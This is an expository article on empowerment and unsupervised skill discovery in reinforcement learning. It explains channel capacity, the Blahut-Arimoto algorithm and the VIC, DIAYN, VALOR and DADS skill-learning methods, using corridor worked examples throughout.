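# Empowerment and skill discovery: do learned skills increase an agent's control?

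## Skills, information and empowerment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that acts on its surroundings) learns by trial and error which behaviour earns reward. Unsupervised skill discovery is a family of reinforcement learning methods that train the agent without reward, before it has any task. The agent learns a set of skills, such as walking forward or pushing a block, which a planner or a later stage of training can use. Many of the training objectives derive from empowerment, a quantity from information theory that measures how much an agent can control its own future.

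One reason to want skills is that they reduce the computation needed for planning. A planner looks for a good course of action by comparing sequences of moves, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With three available moves, there are 9 sequences of length two and about 3.5 billion of length twenty. A bounded planner, which can examine only a limited number or length of sequences, cannot plan that far ahead one move at a time. With ten skills that each last ten moves, it has only 100 plans to compare over the same twenty moves, but it can consider only the futures that some combination of those skills leads to.

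A general-purpose learning objective may not produce the skills that increase an agent's control. There is also more than one way to measure control. Empowerment measures, in bits, how many different futures the agent can reliably bring about, while POWER, a measure by Alexander Turner and co-authors, averages how well the agent could do over many possible goals. These measures can disagree, and a skill-learning method may reward something different from either.

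### States, policies and skills

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The definition normally also includes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, but skill discovery leaves it out during training.

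In a small example, an agent moves along a corridor of nine cells, numbered 1 to 9. The state is the agent's current cell. The actions are left, stay and right, and moving into the wall at either end leaves the agent where it is.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule for choosing actions, such as "step right in every cell". A skill, which some papers call an option, is a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ that the agent follows for several steps, where the label $z$ determines which skill it follows. Label 1 might stand for "keep going left" and label 2 for "go to cell 5 and wait there". *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) instead takes labels from a continuous space, such as the surface of a sphere, so that one trained policy can hold any number of skills.

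To compare skills one needs a description of where each of them takes the agent. The usual choice is the discounted state occupancy, the share of time that a policy spends in each state when later moments count for less:

$$\rho_z(s) = (1-\gamma)\left[P_0(s) + \gamma P_1(s) + \gamma^2 P_2(s) + \dots\right]$$

Here $P_t(s)$ is the probability that skill $z$ has brought the agent to state $s$ after $t$ steps from its starting state, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weight of later moments shrinks. If $\gamma = 0.5$ and the agent starts in cell 5 and keeps stepping right, half of its occupancy lies in cell 5, a quarter in cell 6, an eighth in cell 7, a sixteenth in cell 8, and the remaining sixteenth in cell 9, where it stays against the wall. Equivalently, if the agent stops after each moment with probability $1-\gamma$, the occupancy is the distribution of the state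 in which it stops. $S_+$ denotes that random state. With a larger $\gamma$, the agent stops later on average, so the horizon is longer.

### Measuring a choice in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a random variable $X$ it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and a position spread evenly over five cells has $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$.

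Mutual information measures how many bits one variable reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about $S$ minus the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known:

$$I(Z;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$$

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to switch a lamp on. If the lamp always works, its light shows how the coin landed, so the mutual information between the toss and the light is 1 bit. If the lamp is broken, the mutual information is 0.

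The result depends on how the person uses the switch as well as on the wiring. Someone who always chooses "on" transmits nothing through a perfectly good lamp, because the light could not have been otherwise. Channel capacity removes this dependence. A channel, in information theory, is anything that turns an input into an output with certain probabilities, and its capacity is the largest mutual information obtainable by choosing how often to use each input:

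$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

The working lamp has a capacity of 1 bit however its owner uses it. Noise lowers capacity steeply. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) gives the example of a binary signal that flips a quarter of the time, which reduces the capacity from 1 bit to about 0.19 bits.

### Empowerment as a channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv applied this framework to an agent and its surroundings in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a utility function that does not have to be redesigned for each new task, and they started from the observation that animals and people tend to seek situations that leave more options open. In the board game Othello, for example, it helps to have many legal moves. Counting the available actions is not an adequate measure, because several actions can have the same result and one action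 can have several possible results.

Their solution treats the agent as the sender of a message and its own later sensor reading as the receiver. The agent picks a sequence of $n$ actions, the world responds, and $n$ steps later the sensor shows something. The $n$-step empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n ; S_{t+n})$$

where $A_t^n$ stands for the whole sequence of actions from time $t$. It is zero when every sequence has the same perceived result, and it grows with the number of results that the agent can tell apart and bring about at will. The definition contains no reward and no goal.

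In a deterministic world, where each sequence has exactly one outcome, the formula collapses to a count. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the derivation. Knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so $H(S \mid A) = 0$ and the mutual information equals $H(S)$. Entropy is largest when all possible outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can arrange this by choosing one sequence for each reachable state and using these equally often. Hence

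$$\mathcal{E} = \log_2 (\text{number of reachable states})$$

In the corridor with a horizon of two steps, an agent in the centre cell can end in any of the five cells from 3 to 7, which gives it 2.32 bits of empowerment. From an end cell it can reach only three cells (1.58 bits), and from the cell next to the end it can reach four (2 bits). The centre has more empowerment because the walls are too far away to limit where the agent can go in two steps. With a horizon of eight steps, the agent can reach all nine cells from anywhere, so every cell has the same empowerment, $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits.

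An agent's empowerment also depends on what it can sense. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, computes five-step empowerment for an agent in an open grid with a box. The agent can move to the four adjacent cells or stay. Far from the box, its empowerment is $\log_2 61 \approx 5.93$ bits. If the agent cannot push the box, the box blocks some paths, and empowerment near it falls to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and perceive where it is, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can end in the same cell with the box in different positions. If the agent can push the box but not perceive it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, because the measure counts only effects that reach the agent's sensor.

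The agent's body also affects its empowerment. In simulations in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), flying and climbing agents rearranged the blocks of their world to raise their own empowerment, and a world that suited one kind mostly gave the other less empowerment. A state's empowerment therefore always depends on the combination of body, sensors, world and horizon.

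Someone must also know how the channel behaves. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the environment's true probabilities, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. An agent with a bad model of the world can overestimate or underestimate its control.

### What noise does to the corridor

If the corridor floor is slippery, so that each attempted step has a one in ten chance of leaving the agent in place, the agent's empowerment at the centre falls from 2.32 to 1.82 bits. It can still reach all five cells, so a count of reachable cells would not change. With the best choice of action sequences, the final cell has an entropy of 2.29 bits, but 0.47 of those come from the slips rather than the agent's choices, which leaves 1.82 bits under its control. In an end cell, empowerment falls from 1.58 to 1.18 bits.

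If half of all steps fail, empowerment at the centre is only 0.96 bits, less than one reliable yes-or-no choice, even though five cells are still reachable. The best way to use the channel is now to choose only among "left twice", "stay" and "right twice", because the results of sequences that aim one cell away are too easy to confuse with the others. Noise thus reduces both the number of behaviours worth telling apart and the bits that each carries, which will matter for methods that have to decide how many skills to learn.

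### Computing the capacity, and where the computation fails

Outside the deterministic case one has to search for the best distribution over action sequences. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. As Salge and colleagues describe it, the algorithm begins by giving every sequence the same probability. For each sequence $a$ it then computes how far the outcomes of that sequence differ from the average outcome of all sequences together:

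$$d_a = \sum_s p(s \mid a) \log \frac{p(s \mid a)}{\sum_{a'} p(s \mid a')\,p(a')}$$

This quantity is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each sequence by $\exp(d_a)$, rescales the results to sum to one, and repeats. This shifts probability from redundant sequences to those with distinctive outcomes. The average of the $d_a$ is the current estimate of empowerment, and the algorithm stops when an iteration changes this estimate by no more than a chosen threshold.

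The corridor without slips illustrates the update. From the centre, three of the nine two-step sequences end where they began ("stay, stay", "left, right" and "right, left"), two end one cell to the left, two end one cell to the right, and one reaches each outermost cell. An agent that picks among the nine at random therefore returns to the centre too often, and its choice conveys only 2.20 bits. The first update multiplies the probability of each sequence that reaches an outermost cell by 9, of each that ends one cell away by 4.5, and of each that returns to the centre by 3. After rescaling, the agent reaches each of the five cells with probability one fifth, and the estimate reaches the correct 2.32 bits after this single update, although the algorithm needs more rounds when there are slips.

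In small worlds this works well enough that newer methods can be checked against it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses it to compute the maximum empowerment of positions in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, stopping when successive estimates differ by less than a millionth of a bit.

The algorithm is impractical in large worlds, mainly because there are too many action sequences. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) gives the number as $|A|^n$ for $|A|$ actions and $n$ steps, so each extra step multiplies the work by the number of actions. The paper also notes that each state requires a separate optimisation, which doesn't reuse the solutions for neighbouring states. The algorithm also needs the outcome probabilities of every sequence. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) extends it to continuous states by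 replacing the sum over outcomes with an integral, but still assumes that these probabilities are known. According to *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), estimating these quantities by sampling takes too much computation for a robot that must act in real time.

An obvious remedy is to try only a random subset of the sequences. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) mentions earlier work that did this for 15 steps with 12 options at each, where the full set has about 15 quadrillion sequences. Random sampling is least accurate where a specific course of action opens up many futures. In the paper's example, a narrow bridge leads to a large open area, but few random sequences cross it, so the estimate leaves out most of the empowerment that the bridge provides.

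The measure of control therefore has the same problem as the bounded planner. Klyubin and colleagues had already described a way to shrink this problem in their paper on the box. If many action sequences lead to only two different distributions of outcomes, the agent can treat them as two "meta-actions". This reduces the nine sequences in the slip-free corridor to five. Skill learning can be seen as an attempt to find such meta-actions from experience, without listing all the sequences first.

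### Fixed sequences and policies that react

The channel in the 2005 definition of empowerment takes an action sequence as its input, and the agent commits to the whole sequence before the first step. This is called open-loop control. In closed-loop control, each action can depend on what the agent has observed so far. Salge and colleagues hypothesized in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would require much more computation. Without noise, feedback makes no difference, because the agent can predict everything it would observe.

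On the slippery floor, feedback can help. If the agent aims to end up one cell to the left, the fixed sequence "left, stay" succeeds nine times in ten. A policy that steps left, checks, and tries again only if the first step failed succeeds 99 times in 100. Feedback doesn't help with a target two cells away, because both steps have to work. The table gives the corridor's two-step empowerment, in bits, when the channel inputs are fixed sequences and when they are policies that react.

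| Chance that a step fails | Centre, fixed | Centre, reacting | End, fixed | End, reacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.32 | 2.32 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The gains are modest and do not change which cell is best, but in more hazardous environments they can. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) introduces a grid called the Windy Bridge, where a three-step bridge between cells of water connects a cramped area on the left to a large open one on the right. Wind sometimes pushes the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and if the agent lands in the water, its empowerment is permanently zero. When empowerment is computed from fixed action sequences, it falls towards the middle of the bridge and recovers only beyond it, because most of those sequences end in the water.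 An agent that always moves towards higher empowerment therefore stays trapped on the left. When the calculation allows the agent to react to the wind, empowerment rises steadily across the bridge and the agent crosses.

Averaged over all cells, open-loop and closed-loop empowerment are equal without wind. As the wind grows stronger, both fall and the gap between them widens. Tiomkin and colleagues define the closed-loop version as the information that the final state shares with the actions and the observed states along the way, taken together. As they acknowledge, this includes the influence of noise, so the gap may not come entirely from greater control. An agent that drifts at random and has only one possible action would have zero open-loop empowerment but a positive closed-loop score, because its previous position helps predict its current one. They chose this definition because a variant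 of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can compute it.

Another closed-loop definition, from Capdepuy, uses directed information, a version of mutual information that James Massey introduced in 1990 for channels with feedback. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies directed information to whole trajectories. Ji and colleagues make the skill label $Z$ the input of the channel. The agent picks the label at the start, independently of any later wind or slips, and the policy for that label can react to them. Any information the later state carries about $Z$ must therefore come from the agent's choice. This is the natural form for studying skills, and the reacting columns of the table use it with a fixed horizon of two steps.

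### What could be controlled, and what a skill set controls

A channel's capacity describes its best possible use, regardless of who uses it. Klyubin and colleagues wrote in 2005 that what an agent could do to the world generally differs from the change it actually causes. Capdepuy made this distinction explicit in his doctoral thesis, under the heading "Potential and Actual Information Flow". He argues that empowerment is a potential quantity and does not depend on the agent's policy. The actual information flow is the information the agent sends with the controller it has.

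Ji and colleagues took up the distinction in October 2026 and restated it for skills. Their effective empowerment belongs to one particular set of skills $\pi$ at one starting state $s_0$. It is the mutual information that this set achieves when the agent draws its labels uniformly at random:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0) = I(Z; S_+) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\rho_z \,\|\, \bar{\rho})\right]$$

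The right-hand side is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between $\rho_z$, the state occupancy of each skill from $s_0$, and $\bar{\rho}$, the occupancy of all skills mixed together. It is large when each skill leads somewhere that the others seldom go. Potential empowerment is the most that any skill set could achieve from the same state:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0)$$

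This definition differs from the 2005 one in two respects. It replaces fixed action sequences with policies that react, and the outcome is the state at a random stopping time governed by $\gamma$ instead of the state after exactly $n$ steps. Ji and colleagues prove that requiring uniform labels loses no generality, even though a capacity is supposed to range over all input distributions. The label space is continuous, so a behaviour that should be used more often can occupy more of the labels.

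The corridor shows how far effective empowerment can differ from potential empowerment. With a two-step horizon and no slips, an agent whose only skills are "left twice" and "right twice" can reach cells 3 and 7 from the centre, and cells 1 and 3 from the left end. Its effective empowerment is 1 bit in both places, although the potential empowerment is 2.32 bits at the centre and 1.58 at the left end. Adding a third skill, "stay", raises effective empowerment to 1.58 bits at the centre but lowers it to 0.92 at the left end, where "stay" and "left twice" have the same result. A skill set gives a lower bound on a state's potential empowerment. The quality of the skills determines how close the bound is and whether it ranks states correctly.

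In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), potential empowerment measures how good a state is, and effective empowerment measures how good a set of policies is from a particular state. Pursuing one or the other leads to different behavior, which Ji and colleagues illustrate with a hiker on a mountain with many trails. A hiker who seeks potential empowerment climbs to the peak because every trail is open from there, but stays at the top and never takes one. A hiker who exercises effective empowerment walks down, taking a different trail for each label. Tiomkin and colleagues likewise stress that empowerment-driven agents in general use trial sequences only to compute the value of a state and never carry them out.

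The climbing policy uses potential empowerment as its reward and maximises the discounted sum of $\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_t)$ over the states it visits. This policy is much harder to train than a skill set, because the reward for each state is itself the result of an optimisation over all skill sets from that state, and the agent needs this reward for every state it might enter. According to Ji and colleagues, no earlier work had maximised potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional, continuous settings, whereas many papers on skill learning maximise effective empowerment or something close to it, and some call what they maximise simply "empowerment".

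Those methods also generally assume a fixed starting state. Training then improves what the agent can do from that state but gives it no incentive to start from a better one. An agent that practises from the end of the corridor can learn a skill for each of the three cells within reach and achieve all 1.58 bits available there. Its score would not reflect the 2.32 bits available at the centre, four steps away.

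## Learning skills by making them distinguishable

An agent can learn a set of skills without external reward by practising until the skills are easy to tell apart. Each skill has a label, and if an observer can work out the label from the result alone, the label must have influenced the result. In practice, the observer is a neural network classifier that takes a state and returns a probability for each label. The agent receives a reward when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability.

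### One pass through the training loop

Suppose the agent in the corridor starts every episode in the centre cell, takes two steps, and has five labels. Training repeats the following procedure.

1. Draw a label $z$ at random from a distribution $p(z)$, which here gives each label a probability of 0.2. The agent keeps this label until the episode ends.
2. Let the agent act according to $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, and note the cell $s$ in which it ends.
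3. Compute $q(z \mid s)$, the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label when it receives $s$.
4. Give the policy the reward
$$r = \log_2 q(z \mid s) - \log_2 p(z)$$
5. Adjust the classifier so that it gives the correct label a higher probability next time, and adjust the policy, with any reinforcement learning algorithm, so that it earns more reward.

A classifier that has learned nothing returns 0.2 for every label, so the reward is zero. The reward is 1 bit if the classifier returns 0.4 for the correct label and −1 bit if it returns 0.1.

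Before training, the label has almost no effect on what the agent does, so learning starts from chance differences. Label 1 may happen to end in cell 3 slightly more often than the other labels do. The classifier picks up this difference, so ending in cell 3 now earns a positive reward under label 1 and a negative one under the others. The policy then learns to end there more often under label 1 and less often under the others, which makes the classifier more certain. If training succeeds, each label leads to a different cell. The reward is then $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits in every episode, which is the centre's potential empowerment.

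Training can also leave two labels sharing a cell and another cell unused, for an average reward of 1.92 bits. Moving one of the two labels to the unused cell would raise the reward, but the classifier has not been trained on that cell and may return a low probability, which discourages the agent from going there. Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, trace the poor state coverage of several methods to this effect.

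### The bound behind the reward

The reward comes from a lower bound on mutual information. The information that the state carries about the label is

$$I(Z;S) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(z \mid s) - \log_2 p(z)\right]$$

where the average runs over labels and the states they lead to. The difficult term is $p(z \mid s)$, the true share of visits to $s$ that happen under label $z$. Computing it would require knowing how often every skill reaches every state. The classifier's estimate $q(z \mid s)$ takes its place, and the error this causes has a definite sign. For any $q$ at all,

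$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(z \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(z \mid s)\right] + \mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, so leaving out the last term can only make the right-hand side smaller:

$$I(Z;S) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(z \mid s) - \log_2 p(z)\right]$$

The quantity inside the brackets on the right is the reward. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore raises a lower bound on the true mutual information. The gap between the bound and the true value is the classifier's average error. For example, if the agent's only skills are "left twice" and "right twice", the final cell carries 1 bit about the label. A half-trained classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 gives a bound of only 0.68 bits. Better classifier training closes the gap without changing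 the skills.

David Barber and Felix Agakov published the bound in 2003, and Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende applied it to empowerment in 2015, using fixed action sequences as the input. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) replaced the sequences with policies that react to the state, which gave the training loop its present form. Training adjusts both the policy and the classifier to raise the same number, so they cooperate. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with methods that train two networks against each other, which are often unstable.

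### Two ways to divide the same information

Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also begin with the uncertainty about the state:

$$I(Z;S) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$$

Campos and colleagues call the first version the reverse form and the second the forward form. In the reverse form, a skill set is good if many labels are in use and the label can be reliably inferred from the state. In the forward form, it is good if the skills reach many different states and the state can be reliably predicted from the label.

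The two agree in the slippery corridor. Suppose one step in ten fails, and the agent starts at the centre and chooses with equal probability among "left twice", "stay" and "right twice". The label has an entropy of 1.58 bits, of which 0.05 bits remain once the final cell is known, so the mutual information is 1.53 bits. The final cell has an entropy of 2.04 bits, of which 0.51 come from the slips, and subtracting these again gives 1.53 bits.

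In this example, randomness lowers the reward only when it causes one skill to be confused with another. If one step of "right twice" fails, the agent ends in cell 6. No other skill leads there, so a well-trained classifier still identifies the label and the agent receives the full 1.58 bits. If both steps fail, the agent remains in the centre cell, where the classifier gives "stay" a probability of 98%, so the reward for that episode is about −5.1 bits.

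An algorithm built on the reverse form has to estimate $p(z \mid s)$, which is a classification problem. The classifier can ignore everything in the state that does not depend on the label. In one test by Gregor and colleagues, the agent saw two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either one, while the environment chose a random image of each resulting digit from a standard collection. There were 100 controllable combinations but 3.6 billion possible pairs of images. With sequences of ten actions, the agent reached the equivalent of 99.5 distinguishable outcomes without having to model the handwriting.

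The forward form requires a model of the states themselves. The algorithm estimates $p(s \mid z)$ with a network that predicts where each skill leads, and it also needs $p(s)$, the distribution of states across all skills. Such a model would have to account for the handwriting, but a planner can use its predictions later. The guarantee is also weaker. An imperfect approximation of $p(s \mid z)$ can only lower the estimate and an imperfect approximation of $p(s)$ can only raise it, so when the algorithm approximates both, the estimate may be above or below the true mutual information. In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) derive both forms from one general objective and describe the choice between them as whether to express the information in terms of inputs or of hidden variables such as skills.

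### What has to reveal the skill

The loop does not specify what information the classifier or predictive model should use. Four early methods use different information, and each choice favours different behaviour.

Variational intrinsic control (VIC), by Gregor and colleagues, shows the classifier the state in which the skill ends. DIAYN, named after the initials of the paper by Eysenbach and colleagues, shows it one state at a time from anywhere in the episode and gives a reward at every step. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced VALOR, which shows the classifier the trajectory, the ordered series of states. All three methods use the reverse form. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Sharma and colleagues, 2019) introduced DADS, which uses the forward form and measures how much the label reveals about the next state when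 the current one is already known.

Two pairs of skills show how the methods differ. In the first pair, the agent starts in the centre of the slip-free corridor, walks two cells left or two cells right, and waits there for two steps. In the second, it walks once around a square of four cells, clockwise or anticlockwise, and returns to its starting point after four steps. The table shows how many bits of information each method's evidence carries about the label. The values for DIAYN and DADS are averages over the episode.

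| Method | Evidence | Information term | Left or right, then wait | Clockwise or anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIC | final state | $I(Z;S_T)$ | 1 | 0 |
| DIAYN | each state along the way | $I(Z;S)$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| VALOR | whole trajectory | $I(Z;\tau)$ | 1 | 1 |
| DADS | next state, given the current one | $I(Z;S' \mid S)$ | 0.25 | 1 |

VIC and DIAYN cannot separate the two circles, because both circles end in the same place and spend the same time in each cell. VALOR separates them by the order in which the agent visits the cells. DADS separates them because the label determines which way the agent leaves each cell. With the first pair, however, only the first step adds to the DADS measure. Once the agent has moved left or right, its position reveals the label, so the label doesn't help predict the next state.

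DIAYN's value is 0.8 because both skills share the starting cell, which accounts for one of the episode's five moments. DIAYN can still learn overlapping skills. Eysenbach and colleagues placed an agent in a hallway that opened into a large room, and it learned skills that all passed through the hallway and separated in the room, giving up reward early in the episode to earn more later.

DIAYN also has an additional term for randomness. Its complete objective is

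$$I(S;Z) + H(A \mid S) - I(A;Z \mid S) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) + H(A \mid S, Z)$$

where $A$ is the action. The last term on the right rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. Two skills whose regions touch will stray into each other's territory if they act randomly, so the term pushes them apart. The subtracted term on the left removes information that the actions alone carry about the label. An arm that presses harder on a cup without moving it has changed its action but not the world, and an outside observer would see no difference. VALOR likewise withholds the actions from its classifier, because the agent could otherwise signal its label through them and ignore its surroundings.

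In DADS, a network $q(s' \mid s, z)$ predicts the next state $s'$, and the reward compares its prediction for the agent's own label with the average over $L$ other labels drawn from the prior:

$$r = \log q(s' \mid s, z) - \log \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q(s' \mid s, z_i)$$

The agent gets a high reward when it makes a move that the model assigns a high probability under the current skill and a low probability under most others.

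### What the first versions learned

Gregor and colleagues tested VIC on a two-dimensional grid with five actions. After each step, the environment pushed the agent in a random direction with probability 0.2. The agent had 30 equally likely skill labels, so the largest possible reward was $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits. Each skill ended with probability 0.05 per step and so lasted 20 steps on average. After training, the 30 skills took the agent to different, localised parts of the grid.

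This worked with a simple linear model. It failed with neural networks until the researchers alternated between training the policy with the reward held fixed and training the reward with the policy held fixed. They attributed the difficulty to a reward that is noisy and keeps changing as the classifier learns. They therefore introduced a second algorithm without separate labels, in which a network infers each action that led to the final observation from that observation. On a grid of 25 by 25 cells divided into four rooms, 25-step trajectories from this algorithm conveyed about 8.7 bits, equivalent to 403 reliably reachable cells. When the environment pushed the agent at random, policies that reacted to the current state reached the equivalent of 45.9 cells, against 4.7 for fixed sequences of the same length. This benefit from feedback is much larger than in the short corridor, but the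 results come from the second algorithm and are weak evidence of how well VIC's explicit labels would scale.

DIAYN moved skill discovery from grids to simulated robots. Eysenbach and colleagues trained it on a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper, and a four-legged ant whose state has 111 dimensions. Without a reward for movement, the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip, and to fall over. The ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curves, but not to walk in a straight line.

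The researchers then tested whether such skills help with a task. A second policy chose a skill every 100 steps for the ant and every 10 steps for the half-cheetah. The ant had to visit five waypoints in a fixed order, with a reward only on reaching each one, and the half-cheetah had to clear hurdles. On both tasks this method outperformed two standard reinforcement learning algorithms and one that adds a bonus for exploration. The ant did better still when the classifier received only the position of the ant's centre of mass, but this required knowing in advance that position would matter. In a separate test, starting from the best skill sped up learning on all three robots, but the comparison did not count the steps spent practising without reward.

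Achiam and colleagues compared VIC, DIAYN and VALOR under equal conditions, with 64 labels and three random seeds per method. They measured how far the half-cheetah, the ant and a simulated swimmer travelled and how often the ant turned in a circle. The methods gave similar results. DIAYN learned fastest, which the researchers attributed to its reward at every step, but its skills were more likely to move to a fixed target and stay there. VALOR could learn qualitatively different behaviour because it used changes in position between 11 moments of the trajectory. The researchers called their measures partly subjective and warned against treating the comparison as definitive.

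Training became harder as the number of labels grew, so the researchers began with few and added more whenever the classifier gave the correct label a probability of about 0.86. With 64 labels, a skill set that reaches this threshold carries at least 5.8 bits of information. A simulated hand reached it in fewer than 2,000 rounds of training, while a complex humanoid had mastered only 40 labels after 15,000 rounds, and its movements looked extremely unnatural. A simple point-shaped agent learned hundreds of distinguishable behaviours, but the researchers cautioned that the procedure might only be dividing existing behaviour into finer classes. The number of bits doesn't measure how much the skills differ, and skills that barely move the agent can score well.

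The VALOR paper also reports a less favourable result. An ant robot using fixed VALOR skills learned to get through a maze much faster than one using random skills, but only about as quickly as one trained from scratch with its ordinary actions.

DADS produced a more regular set of skills on the same family of simulated robots. Sharma and colleagues report that the half-cheetah learned to run in both directions, but that the objective discouraged flips because the landing was hard to predict. As in the slippery corridor, unpredictability should lower the reward only if it makes skills easier to confuse, and a robot that lands in a random pose may well end up where another skill would have taken it. The skill labels came from a continuous space, which Sharma and colleagues present as new for skill discovery. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*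 (2020) describes a version of DADS that reuses past experience to reduce the amount of practice needed, tested on D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot.

### Where the objectives part from empowerment

Eysenbach and colleagues write that their method, DIAYN, can be interpreted as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are its skills. This interpretation is correct for effective empowerment, and the connection is nearly exact. When rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the expected sum of the classifier's rewards is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times a lower bound on $I(Z;S_+)$, the quantity that Ji and colleagues use to define effective empowerment. DIAYN's objective also includes a randomness bonus, which rewards random actions equally even if they change nothing.

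None of the four objectives rewards an agent for reaching a state with high potential empowerment, and in a standard training run every episode starts from the same state or a fixed distribution of states. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) points out that DIAYN and VALOR also run a single skill for the whole episode. The reward depends on whether the classifier can identify that skill, not on how many skills the agent could still carry out afterwards.

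On the Windy Bridge of Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, for example, one label might stand for "walk into the water". If no other skill leads there, the classifier identifies the label with certainty and the agent receives the highest possible reward, even though its empowerment stays at zero once it is in the water. A skill that crosses the bridge into the open area on the right would not receive a higher reward. Both skills add to what the agent can do from its starting state, but an agent that valued potential empowerment would choose only the second.

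Gregor and colleagues recognized this distinction, writing that an agent seeking empowerment should head for states where it expects to have the most control after learning, since its current abilities may be a poor guide. VIC keeps a running estimate of the reward available from each starting state, which such an agent could use to decide where to go. In their experiments, they train and evaluate the skills but leave this use of the estimate to future work.

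Another difference comes from the choice of evidence, because empowerment in the 2005 definition concerns only the final state, and a trajectory can carry more information than that. From the centre of the slip-free corridor, the nine two-step sequences produce nine different trajectories but only five final cells. VALOR's information term could therefore reach $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, while empowerment is 2.32 bits. The extra bits record the agent's route, which is useful if later tasks concern ways of moving, such as walking in a circle, but they do not give the agent more control over where it ends up.

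A set of $N$ skills cannot convey more than $\log_2 N$ bits, however many outcomes the state allows. Most of these methods also fix how often the agent uses each skill.

### How often to use each skill

VIC, as Gregor and colleagues first formulated it, learns the distribution $p(z)$ together with the skills, so the agent uses a label more often if it earns a high reward. This matches the definition of channel capacity, but in training it can leave the agent using only a few skills. Eysenbach and colleagues ran VIC with a learned distribution on the half-cheetah and tracked the effective number of skills, which is the number of equally likely labels that would have the same entropy. It quickly fell to a handful. The agent sampled labels that were already distinctive more often, which gave them more training and left the others with too little to improve. DIAYN avoids this by fixing the distribution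 at uniform, and Gregor and colleagues had also fixed it in their grid experiments.

Ji and colleagues use a small counterexample to show a drawback of a uniform distribution. An agent in a starting state chooses a number $a$ between 0 and 1. It then moves to state $s_1$ with probability $\beta a$ and otherwise to state $s_2$, where $\beta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The agent has two skills, each a choice of $a$. They convey the most information when one is $a = 0$ and the other is $a = 1$. With $\beta = 1/2$, the first skill always leads to $s_2$, and the second leads to either state with equal probability.

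Let $w$ be the probability of using the second, noisy skill. The agent then reaches $s_1$ with probability $w/2$. Each use of the noisy skill leaves one bit of uncertainty about the outcome, and the reliable skill leaves none, so

$$I(Z;S) = h(w/2) - w$$

where $h(x)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $x$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1 - w/2}{w/2} = 1$$

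so $s_2$ should be four times as likely as $s_1$. That requires $w = 2/5$. The agent does best if it uses the noisy skill two times in five and the reliable skill three times in five, which yields 0.322 bits. With equal probabilities it gets 0.311 bits. The noisy skill adds variety to the outcomes but also adds uncertainty that the label cannot explain, and at equal use the second effect is slightly too large.

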